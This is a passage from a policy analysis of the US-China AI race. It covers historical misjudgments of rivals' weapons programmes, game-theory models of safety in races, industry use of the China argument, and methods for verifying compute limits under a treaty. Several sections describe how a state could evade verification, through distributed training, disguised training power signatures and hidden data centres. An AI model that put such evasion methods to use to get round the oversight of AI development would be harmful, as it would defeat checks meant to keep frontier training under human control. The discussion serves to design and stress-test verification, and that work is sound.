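The agencies may know far more than they publish. ChinaTalk's analysts hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate of China's compute, but point out that Washington cannot know how China uses rented chips unless cloud companies identify their customers. The cryptography announcement also leaves unclear how much the government knew. The three federal bodies wrote that "American SI [super intelligence] companies have disclosed discoveries" to them, which suggests that the companies knew something the government did not. But an agency that had already found the weaknesses would have had good reason to keep them secret. Agencies have also misjudged foreign weapons programmes, even with secret sources.

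### Which decisions the evidence can support

Governments can act on what is already public without knowing the true frontier. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network, which justifies better defences whatever unreleased models Moonshot has. Leading Chinese models in 2026 have followed American ones by less than a year, so a government can sensibly plan for any ability now on sale in the United States to be available from a Chinese company within about a year, possibly as a free download. Unreleased models could make that period shorter, but the plan would still be sound.

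The evidence also supports action on chip exports. Trade statistics, criminal cases and the testimony of Nvidia's chief executive all indicate that restricted chips reach China in large numbers despite the present controls. The evidence does not establish whether closing the remaining routes would slow Chinese developers by three months or by two years, because that depends on how efficient their algorithms are and how they allocate their chips.

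Public evidence is too imprecise to show whether the United States could slow down alone and keep its lead. Amodei proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The upper end of that range is close to the public lag of 93 days that Raschka measured in early December. If American companies hold their models back two months longer than Chinese companies do, the real lead is about five months, and the United States would still be ahead after the wait. If Chinese companies hold theirs back two months longer, the lead is about one month and would disappear during the wait. Public evidence makes the first case more likely, but not by enough to reassure a government that thinks losing the lead would be a disaster.

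A freeze at present levels poses a problem for both governments because each knows or can find out how advanced its own companies' internal models are, but has to guess at the other country's. Pachocki's proposal that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss would give the governments a specific measure to compare. For this to work between countries, Chinese developers would have to test their unreleased models on the same text that American developers use and let others see the results.

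## What happens when a rival's progress is misjudged

Governments have made large decisions about weapons while badly misjudging a rival's progress. In the three cases below, troops, satellites or defectors eventually revealed the truth, so it is possible to see how wrong the estimates were and what harm they did.

### The German bomb

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in a letter that the discovery might lead to a bomb, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Allied intelligence later learned that Germany wanted more Norwegian heavy water, which physicists could use in a reactor. Germany also had some of the best physicists in the world, so the Americans and British assumed Germany might be ahead.

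The Alsos mission, a group of American soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies across Europe, found that the American atomic bomb project was far ahead of Germany's. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. The German army had judged in 1942 that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and the work had shrunk to reactor experiments. The reactor that Alsos found in a cave at Haigerloch in April 1945 had never sustained a chain reaction.

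The news that Germany was not building a bomb did not stop the American project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos after hearing it, but nearly everyone else stayed, and they tested the weapon in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) see uncertainty about Germany as one reason the United States put speed before safety. Edward Teller had feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged a delay for more calculations. His colleagues showed that ignition was improbable, but some of them worried until the test was over. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

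The fear that Germany was building an atomic bomb was reasonable on the evidence available in 1939. A government that insisted on proof before acting would have had to wait until late 1944, when a US mission found papers in Strasbourg indicating that the German program had made little progress.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to America. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so the lack of pictures of missile sites proved little. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States had fallen behind.

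In August 1960 a satellite returned the first usable film from orbit, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union actually had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had 40.

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the mistaken belief led to a dangerous build-up, which took the American total above 1,000 missiles by 1965. But most of those missiles came after the correction. The false estimate helped to start the programme, which by 1961 had contracts, bases and political supporters that did not depend on the estimate. Making the truth public may also have been dangerous. Some historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because American officials had publicly exposed his bluff in October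 1961.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The United States gave up offensive biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention with the Soviet Union and Britain. The convention bans developing and producing such weapons. It has no formal inspection process (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*) and relies on members to report on themselves.

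The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place in closed cities that most maps left out, under an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, but scientists outside government disagreed about it for more than a decade. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992.

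For about 17 years, the West underestimated what the Soviet Union was doing. Soviet scientists, meanwhile, overestimated the United States. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, they cited the danger that the United States would catch up as a reason for putting performance before safety, although the United States had left the race before the convention existed.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

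In 1960, missiles stood on large, fixed launch sites, and their destructive power was roughly known. Once satellites could photograph a rival's whole country, counting the sites was almost enough to measure its missile strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Two data centres that look identical in a photograph may hold models whose capabilities are a year apart.

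AI is closer to biological weapons in how hard it is for outsiders to judge a rival's progress. The same laboratory can do permitted and forbidden work, a small group can make the important advance, and outsiders may learn of it only from an accident or a defector. But foreigners can test the models that Chinese companies release, which gives them a minimum estimate of China's capabilities. They had no such access to Soviet anthrax, which the Soviet Union never offered to foreign laboratories for testing.

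There is also less time to correct a misjudgment about AI. The belief in a missile gap lasted about four years, from Sputnik to the revised estimate of 1961. Leading Chinese models now trail American ones by months on public tests, so if a correction took four years, the models it concerned would no longer be in use.

### When knowing more raises the danger

The Americans would have had less reason to hurry in 1942 or 1958 if they had known the truth. Whether better information about rivals makes a race safer depends on what the information is. A competitor can relax if it learns that its rival is far behind, but may take more risks if it learns that the two are level.

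*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

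A successful winner gets 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more skill counts compared with cutting corners. Safety can never fall by more than 1, so when µ is large, recklessness seldom makes up for a lack of skill.

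The aim is to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Two teams that don't know anyone's capability, even their own, choose the same safety level *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each extra win adds *se* to its payoff, because winning gives *s* and losing gives (1 − *e*)*s*. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now less safe, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(2*e*).

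If each team knows only its own capability *x*, the same reasoning gives *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*), so weaker teams take greater risks than stronger ones.

If both teams know everything, only the gap Δ between them matters. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the follower must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its payoff from winning is roughly that reduced safety level, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win. The follower stays out when *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses exactly that level, which means a leader with a small gap must accept low safety to stay ahead.

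Safety can't go above 1 in any of the three cases. Averaging over all possible capabilities gives these results for two teams:

| What the teams know | Winner's safety | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(2*e*) | 1 − µ/(2*e*), or 0 if µ is at least 2*e* |
| Their own capability | *x*/(1 + *e*) | 1 − 2µ/(3(1 + *e*)), or (1 + *e*)²/(3µ²) if µ is at least 1 + *e* |
| Both capabilities | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/(3*e*), or *e*/µ − *e*²/(3µ²) if µ is at least *e* |

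Suppose µ is 2, enmity is at its maximum of 1, and the two teams' capabilities are 1.6 and 1.2. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose complete safety and the stronger team wins without risk of disaster. If each knows only its own capability, they choose safety levels of 0.8 and 0.6, and the stronger team still wins, but with a 20 percent risk of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the leader lowers its safety to 0.4, the gap between the two capabilities, and the risk is 60 percent.

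Now let the weaker team's capability be 0.2. A leader that knows only its own capability still runs a 20 percent risk. With public information it sees a gap of 1.4, chooses complete safety and runs no risk at all. Public information therefore helps when the teams are far apart and hurts when they are close. The average over all cases depends on µ and *e*:

| µ | Enmity | Know nothing | Know own capability | Know both |
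|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

The risk is lowest in every row when teams have no information about each other's progress or their own. Public information is usually the most dangerous, because a race between two close rivals is more common than a race in which both are weak. When µ and enmity are both fairly low, though, public information is safer than private. Adding teams usually raises the risk. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 0 to 60 percent with no information, and from 42 to 67 percent with public information.

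Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were almost completely ignorant, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it. That is no longer true of developers who can plot their own progress, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. The realistic choice now is between keeping that information private and making it public.

These teams may be uncertain, but they have the odds right, whereas the Americans of 1958 were mistaken. The same equations can show the effect of a mistake. Suppose that the leader has a capability of 1.6 and the follower 0.2, but the leader believes that the follower has 1.5. The leader sets its safety at 0.1 when it could have had complete safety, and the risk of disaster rises from 0 to 90 percent. In the opposite mistake, the follower has 1.5 and the leader believes it has 0.2. The leader chooses complete safety, and a follower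 that knows the truth can win with safety just under 0.9. The leader then loses the race, but the risk of disaster is only about 10 percent. In this example, overestimating the rival endangers everyone, while underestimating it mainly hurts the side that made the error. A government may still fear underestimating its rival, because it answers to its own citizens.

### When the better team can lose

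Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of this structure but question two of its assumptions. One is that the highest score wins for certain. Research involves luck, so they give the weaker side some chance. If *k* is a country's capability minus its safety, country 1 wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time at *m* = 1, 77 percent at *m* = 6 and 98 percent at *m* = 20.

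If two equal rivals at maximum enmity both take every precaution, each wins half the time and has an expected value of 0.5. If one cuts its safety from 1 to 0.8, it gains a lead of 0.2 but has a 20 percent chance of disaster whenever it wins. At *m* = 1, that lead raises its chance of winning only to 0.55, so its expected value falls to 0.8 × 0.55, or 0.44. At *m* = 6, the same lead raises its chance of winning to 0.77, so its expected value rises to 0.8 × 0.77, or about 0.62. If both know that they are equal, complete safety is stable up to *m* = 2. Above that, each settles at a safety level of 2/*m*, which is a third at *m* = 6 and a tenth at *m* = 20.

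This reverses the earlier result for many races. In the main simulation, with high enmity, secrecy about capabilities was more dangerous than openness when *m* was below 6 and less dangerous when *m* was above 6. As luck comes to matter more, close rivals who know they are close quickly become more careful, while a weak country that knows only its own capability keeps taking risks for longer.

The other assumption is that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case where the loser's safety matters, for example because both countries run dangerous tests during the race. The race is more dangerous in this case, because each country gets less of the benefit of its own caution. Whether openness is safer than secrecy still depends on how likely a small lead is to win the race and how much each side minds losing.

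In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related study of risky technology races, a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a wider gap lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones. Telling a hostile follower that it is far behind may therefore not calm it.

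The historical support for the theory is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues match their predictions to a handful of illustrative cases chosen to fit. Sputnik made a small gap public, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race among its rivals. But Sputnik also led the United States to overestimate Soviet missiles, so it is hard to class simply as a case of good information.

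Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that people treat a race as more decisive when they grow surer of how to win it. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and secrecy and spending grew. AI developers who expect to automate their own research soon are in a position similar to that of 1942, and Amodei's fear that a Chinese lead would bring military domination implies a highly decisive race. But followers can copy published methods or distil a leader's models, so leads in AI have been short and have had little lasting effect. In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager noted that leading laboratories published their results and still invested in safety, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues would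 predict. Laboratories have since become more secretive, which weakens that evidence.

If the race becomes more decisive as it nears a finish, the United States and China would do better to exchange information about capabilities early. Proof that their internal models are as closely matched as their public ones could make both governments less careful.

In both theories, no agreement is possible, and each side can respond to what it learns only by choosing how fast to go. In the assurance game described earlier, however, proof that a rival is keeping its promise of restraint gives each side a reason to keep its own. Armstrong and colleagues themselves suggest agreements as a way out of the worst races, and warn that keeping capabilities secret can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

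### Who gains from a wrong estimate

People who supply information about a rival often have a stake in the decisions it informs. During the missile gap debate, the US Air Force, which would receive the new American missiles, gave higher figures for Soviet missiles than the Army or Navy did. Rendall and colleagues liken the AI industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats.

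A country that is behind can gain when a rival overestimates or underestimates it. Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet strength in the hope that the United States would give up the race and accept Soviet demands, but the Americans built missiles instead. South Africa hid its strength because discovery could have brought isolation or attack. Chinese developers and officials have comparable reasons to overstate or understate their progress. A company looking for customers wants its model to seem as good as the best American ones, and an official who wants Washington to drop its chip controls may want to show that the controls have failed. But a breakthrough that alarmed Washington could bring tighter controls, so a company that made one might prefer to say nothing. It is therefore hard to correct for bias in a single claim from China without knowing which of these motives was behind it.

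American companies also want investors to believe that they are well ahead, but want officials to believe that China is close behind. Even a company that is ahead may want to hide a success, since showing that something can be done encourages rivals to try it.

### The race with China as an argument in Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects examples of American companies using the fear of China to ask for money or lighter rules. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration on AI policy mentioned China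 more than 30 times and cited the need to beat it as a reason to loosen copyright restrictions on training data.

According to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". The official is anonymous and the account is second-hand, but it shows the problem an intelligence agency faces when its informant is also asking for money.

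Defence contractors have used the same argument. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale had a $249 million deal with the Defense Department. The department's request for AI funds more than doubled, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The increase doesn't prove that anyone exaggerated, since a real threat would also justify a larger budget.

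Anthropic and Nvidia agree that the United States is in an AI race with China, but they draw opposite conclusions. Anthropic says the danger from China requires tighter controls on chips. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Either could be right, but each recommends a policy that suits its own business or view of AI, so their agreement about the race adds little evidence about China's progress.

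In May 2026 President Trump used the argument in reverse, to protect an American lead. He was about to sign an order letting developers voluntarily give the government early access to frontier models, so that it could find and fix security flaws before release. The draft ruled out any compulsory licence. The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump said, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Sacks had telephoned him that morning, reportedly to pass on fears that voluntary review would become compulsory licensing and hand China the lead.

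China may have mattered less to the decision than Trump's explanation suggests. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said that the president "just hates regulation". According to PYMNTS, Zuckerberg and Musk also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation, though Musk publicly disputed having pressed for it. The White House released a version of the order on 2 June. Zuckerberg opposed restrictions in 2018 on the grounds that America might fall behind, and Trump postponed the order in 2026 on the grounds that America was ahead. The argument leads to the same policy whichever country is leading, so it does not depend on a good estimate of the gap.

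AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups linked to the industry before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). One network, Leading the Future, argues that regulation helps China, and its main donors include Andreessen Horowitz's founders and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But groups favouring AI safety or opposing the industry on populist grounds spent $44.4 million on the elections, while groups that want lighter rules spent $27.9 million, according to Gage's *The AI factions* (2026).

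The counterargument is that the competition is real, even if some people profit from mentioning it. The test results described earlier are one sign of it, and the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the May order but accept that waiting up to 90 days for a government review would be a real disadvantage in a fast race. Transformer, whose main funder also supports work on catastrophic risks from AI, acknowledges that some of the people who warn about China sincerely believe what they say and have legitimate concerns.

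These facts show that Chinese companies compete with American ones, but not that China's government is racing to reach superintelligence first. Its published plans suggest that it is not. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, is about using AI across industries and mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also has not gathered the country's chips into one project, which a state-led attempt would probably require. A secret programme could contradict the public plans, as the Soviet one did, but moving a large share of China's chips into it would be hard to hide.

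Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on such a race, but could feel compelled to join one if Americans keep insisting that it is under way. There are signs of that pressure. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai in 2025 when the United States published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said the line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

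## Checking chips and training runs

Restraint makes sense for each side in the assurance game only if it has evidence that the other is holding back, so an agreement has to limit something that inspectors can see and count. Most proposals would limit compute. Algorithms and data are easy to copy, but advanced chips are physical objects that draw a great deal of power, and frontier training needs tens of thousands of them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, therefore describes compute as easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms.

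Few firms can make frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC dominates both their manufacture and packaging. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory the chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Because the supply chain is so narrow, inspectors could monitor it at a handful of sites. They would still have to find the chips that already exist and make sure that known chips were not being used for forbidden work.

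### How a training limit and a registration threshold fit together

Suppose that a developer has 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and runs them at 40 percent of that speed on average. Together they perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

At that rate they reach 10^24 FLOP, the level above which the MIRI draft would ban training, in 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days. They reach 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days. Sixteen such chips, the most that the draft would let anyone keep unmonitored, need about five years for 10^24. (The two years given earlier assumed that the chips ran at full speed.)

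The same arithmetic gives the number of chips that a cheat would need in order to finish within a given time:

| Time available | Chips needed for 10^24 FLOP | Chips needed for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | about 965 | about 96,500 |
| 1 year | about 79 | about 7,900 |
| 5 years | about 16 | about 1,600 |

The registration threshold therefore depends on the training limit and on how long the parties are willing to let an owner go unmonitored. A ban on runs above 10^26 FLOP could let people keep a thousand unregistered chips, since it would take them almost eight years to exceed the limit. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, they could exceed it within a month using the same chips.

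A threshold for single clusters does not stop someone from linking many clusters. A hundred clusters of 16 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 18 days if they could work together without losing efficiency. Developers normally put all the chips for a training run in one place because the chips exchange data constantly. In distributed training, each cluster instead works on its own copy of the model, and the clusters combine their results from time to time. Harack and colleagues assume, to be safe, that this will work almost as well as training in one place. Parshall (2026) notes in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that each cluster must still hold the entire model in its memory, so small clusters can only train small models, which need more computation to reach the same ability. Partly for this reason, the MIRI draft sets a memory threshold of 1,280 gigabytes alongside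 its threshold of 16 chips.

### Declaring, counting and tracing chips

Under a system of checks, each government would first declare how many AI chips are on its territory and where they are. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight, so inspectors would confirm the totals. They would then track each new chip from the factory to the data centre where it was installed. They would learn how many chips each country was getting, but not how the chips were designed or what their owners ran on them.

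*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the MIRI review, recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. The chip supply chain is narrow, but a country may have many buildings that could hold a few racks of servers. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking chips from the factory could work with today's technology, since governments could halt production at any plant that refused to cooperate.

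Tracking cannot account for chips that left the factory before it began. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest can be traced only to China in general, and another 3.4 million belong to a mixture of small companies and unknown owners. Even an honest Chinese declaration could be incomplete, because people who bought smuggled chips may not want any government to know. The low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is equivalent to 290,000 H100s. If someone gathered these chips and ran them at 40 percent of top speed, they would perform 10^26 FLOP in about ten days. They are scattered among many owners, but a count could miss that much computing power.

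A government can also check a chip's location from a distance. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip returns its identity, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply received within 10 milliseconds cannot have come from more than 1,500 kilometres away. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the method does not reveal the exact location and would not expose the data the chip is processing. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, because a congested network also causes delay.

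Estimates of the cost of verifying chips' locations differ. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, says a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the cost of a full system as "feasible but non-trivial". That system would include a central operator for the servers, a single body that knows where every chip should be, and inspectors to follow up suspicious results, all of which would cost more than a software update. Nvidia says its chips can already gather the necessary data, but it has resisted endorsing the Chip Security Act, an American bill on the subject.

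The method has gaps that matter more under a treaty than under export controls. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that it reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. It also relies on a secret key inside each chip, and MIRI doubts in its review that current chips could protect the key from a well-resourced state. CSET expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, which would help enforce export controls. A treaty partner would need stronger evidence before concluding that no chips were missing.

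### Inspecting known data centres

Inspectors with physical access could begin almost at once. MIRI's *Summary* of its review, published in 2026, compares them to the inspectors under the START nuclear treaties. They would count the chips in a building, look for signs of tampering, and install cameras to make sure no chips leave. They would not need to see any code, training data or model weights. Their visits would still reveal the site's size and layout, so Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI data centres beside secret military equipment, because every visit would then be a security problem.

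A camera can show that a chip is still in its rack but not what it is computing. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors could fill this gap by working alongside staff on site, asking about their projects and examining the hardware and digital records. On this view, an unapproved training run would be extremely hard to hide, and governments need not wait for new technology. That is plausible for declared sites, where a large run would involve many employees. But such inspections would require the United States and China to let each other's inspectors into their most valuable laboratories, and they would not cover undeclared sites.

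### Finding undeclared sites

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much cooling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains how its researchers look for the chillers in satellite images and then use building permits and hardware specifications to estimate a site's capacity. Governments already have the satellites, and the country being observed doesn't have to cooperate, but the method doesn't reveal what work is done inside. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a site may not establish who is using it.

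According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, which is enough to run the cluster of roughly 10,000 H100s in the calculation above. A hidden site just below that limit would need most of a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, so satellites offer real protection against a violation of that size. The same site would reach 10^24 FLOP in three days. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first task to fail as the permitted amount of compute falls. They also compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals focus more on controlling known facilities than on finding unknown ones.

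Electricity meters could help detect smaller sites. Parshall estimates that 16 H100s and their cooling use about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes, which rules out almost any ordinary house as a site. Among businesses, a small cluster with its own meter would stand out because it runs day and night, whereas a typical business averages about half its peak use. In one sample of buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only 0.8 percent had such steady consumption.

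Utilities already do something similar. Sacramento's electricity company identified customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, about a seventh of what the small cluster uses, and gave their names to the police. In British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing electricity, the power company compared readings along its lines with those at customers' meters and cut the theft by more than 80 percent. Parshall estimates that a typical grower used between 20 and 40 kilowatts.

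Meters cannot pick out a cluster inside a much larger site that already uses a lot of power, so Parshall works out how many of these sites inspectors would have to visit. A cheat who spreads a run across many sites makes each one harder to notice but gives inspectors more chances to find one. Suppose inspectors choose a fraction *f* of all candidate sites at random, and that *n* of the candidates are hiding chips. The probability of finding at least one is about

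1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 100 sites are breaking the rules, inspectors who visit 3 percent of the candidates have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only ten are, they must visit 26 percent for the same chance. In many of Parshall's scenarios, inspectors would make about as many visits in the United States as its workplace safety agency makes each year, roughly 30,000. A single hidden site that could reach 10^27 FLOP in two years would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, even under assumptions that favour the cheater. Only around fifty industrial sites in the United States use that much power.

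Parshall tested the electrical signal on recordings from the Caltech campus, but the national figures are estimates, and they leave out sites that generate their own power off the grid. A greater problem for a treaty is that governments control or can influence their electricity companies. Meter data would help the United States or China catch a company hiding chips from its own government, but a government that was itself cheating could falsify the data before other countries saw it.

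*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines more unusual hiding places for 100,000 H100-equivalents and finds that no single detection method can rule them out. Combining several methods makes concealment much harder, particularly during construction. According to the paper, an ordinary-looking industrial building would be easier to set up in secret than an undersea site, which suggests that inspectors should worry mainly about unremarkable places.

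### Checking what declared chips are doing

Even if inspectors located every chip, they would still have to confirm that none was contributing to a forbidden training run. The usual approach is compute accounting, in which the operator records the work its chips have done and inspectors confirm as much of that record as they can. They then assess whether the remaining unexplained chip time is enough for a violation.

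How much of the chips' work inspectors must confirm depends on the limit. In a year, the 10,000 chips perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. A secret run of 10^26 FLOP would take up four-fifths of the year, so inspectors could rule it out by accounting for a little over a fifth of the work. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take up only 0.8 percent, so they would have to account for more than 99 percent. They would also have to add up the unexplained time at different data centres in case the operators were working together.

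**Reports from the chips.** Some AI chips already have features that let only approved software start, or that support the confidential computing described earlier. Such chips could record traces of their work, which an inspector could check without reading the model or its training data. Baker and colleagues think this would give the clearest view of what chips are doing, but they list unsolved technical problems and "severe security challenges". Each government would have to trust hardware made by a company in the other's country or, in China's case, by TSMC for Nvidia. Harack and colleagues say that no one can check the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They also expect that new chips with better features would need several years to become a meaningful share of the total.

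**Power meters can help detect training runs.** Chips in a training run alternate between heavy calculation and exchanging results about once a second, so the data centre's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference doesn't produce this regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that tracks the rhythm even when its speed changes. In simulations, the software detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs in five minutes, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. It needs a meter that takes only two readings a second, and the meter records nothing about the model.

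A false alarm in 1 percent of five-minute periods would mean about three a day at every data centre, so Kimpson and colleagues also considered a full day's readings together. They tried eight ways of disguising training, and only an extreme version of one of them worked well. Over a day, the software still caught at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small experiments, the disguise also raised the compute needed for the same result by 93 to 267 percent. The MIRI review had expected this kind of classification to be difficult against a determined state. The new results are encouraging, but the power readings came from a mathematical model, not a real data centre, and some other kinds of work share the rhythm that the software detects.

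An inspector can monitor a data centre's traffic by attaching a device called a network tap to the cables that connect it to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap that stores only a hash of each piece of data. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change but can't be used to reconstruct them. The contents stay secret unless an inspector challenges a record, in which case the operator must produce the original data under controlled conditions and show that they give the same hash. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on the outside links would cost less than 0.01 percent of the price of the data centre, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. But a training run inside one building may send little data over those links. Tapping the much heavier traffic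 between the chips inside would reveal more but is harder.

Another option is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Training a model across many chips requires them to exchange updates to its weights, which involves far more data than the text sent and received when a model answers questions (inference). For a model with a trillion parameters, one full update at two bytes per parameter is two terabytes, which would take over four hours to send at one gigabit per second. The MIRI review suggests groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to everything else. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which such limits separated training from inference, and mentions a working prototype by the engineering company Amodo.

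The operator would not have to reveal its work, since the limit applies whatever the chips are doing. But a group of 128 chips could still train a model by itself. At 40 percent of top speed, it would reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months and 10^26 in 62 years. Slow connections therefore suit an agreement that bans only the largest runs, although they would be a less effective limit if clusters exchanged updates less often.

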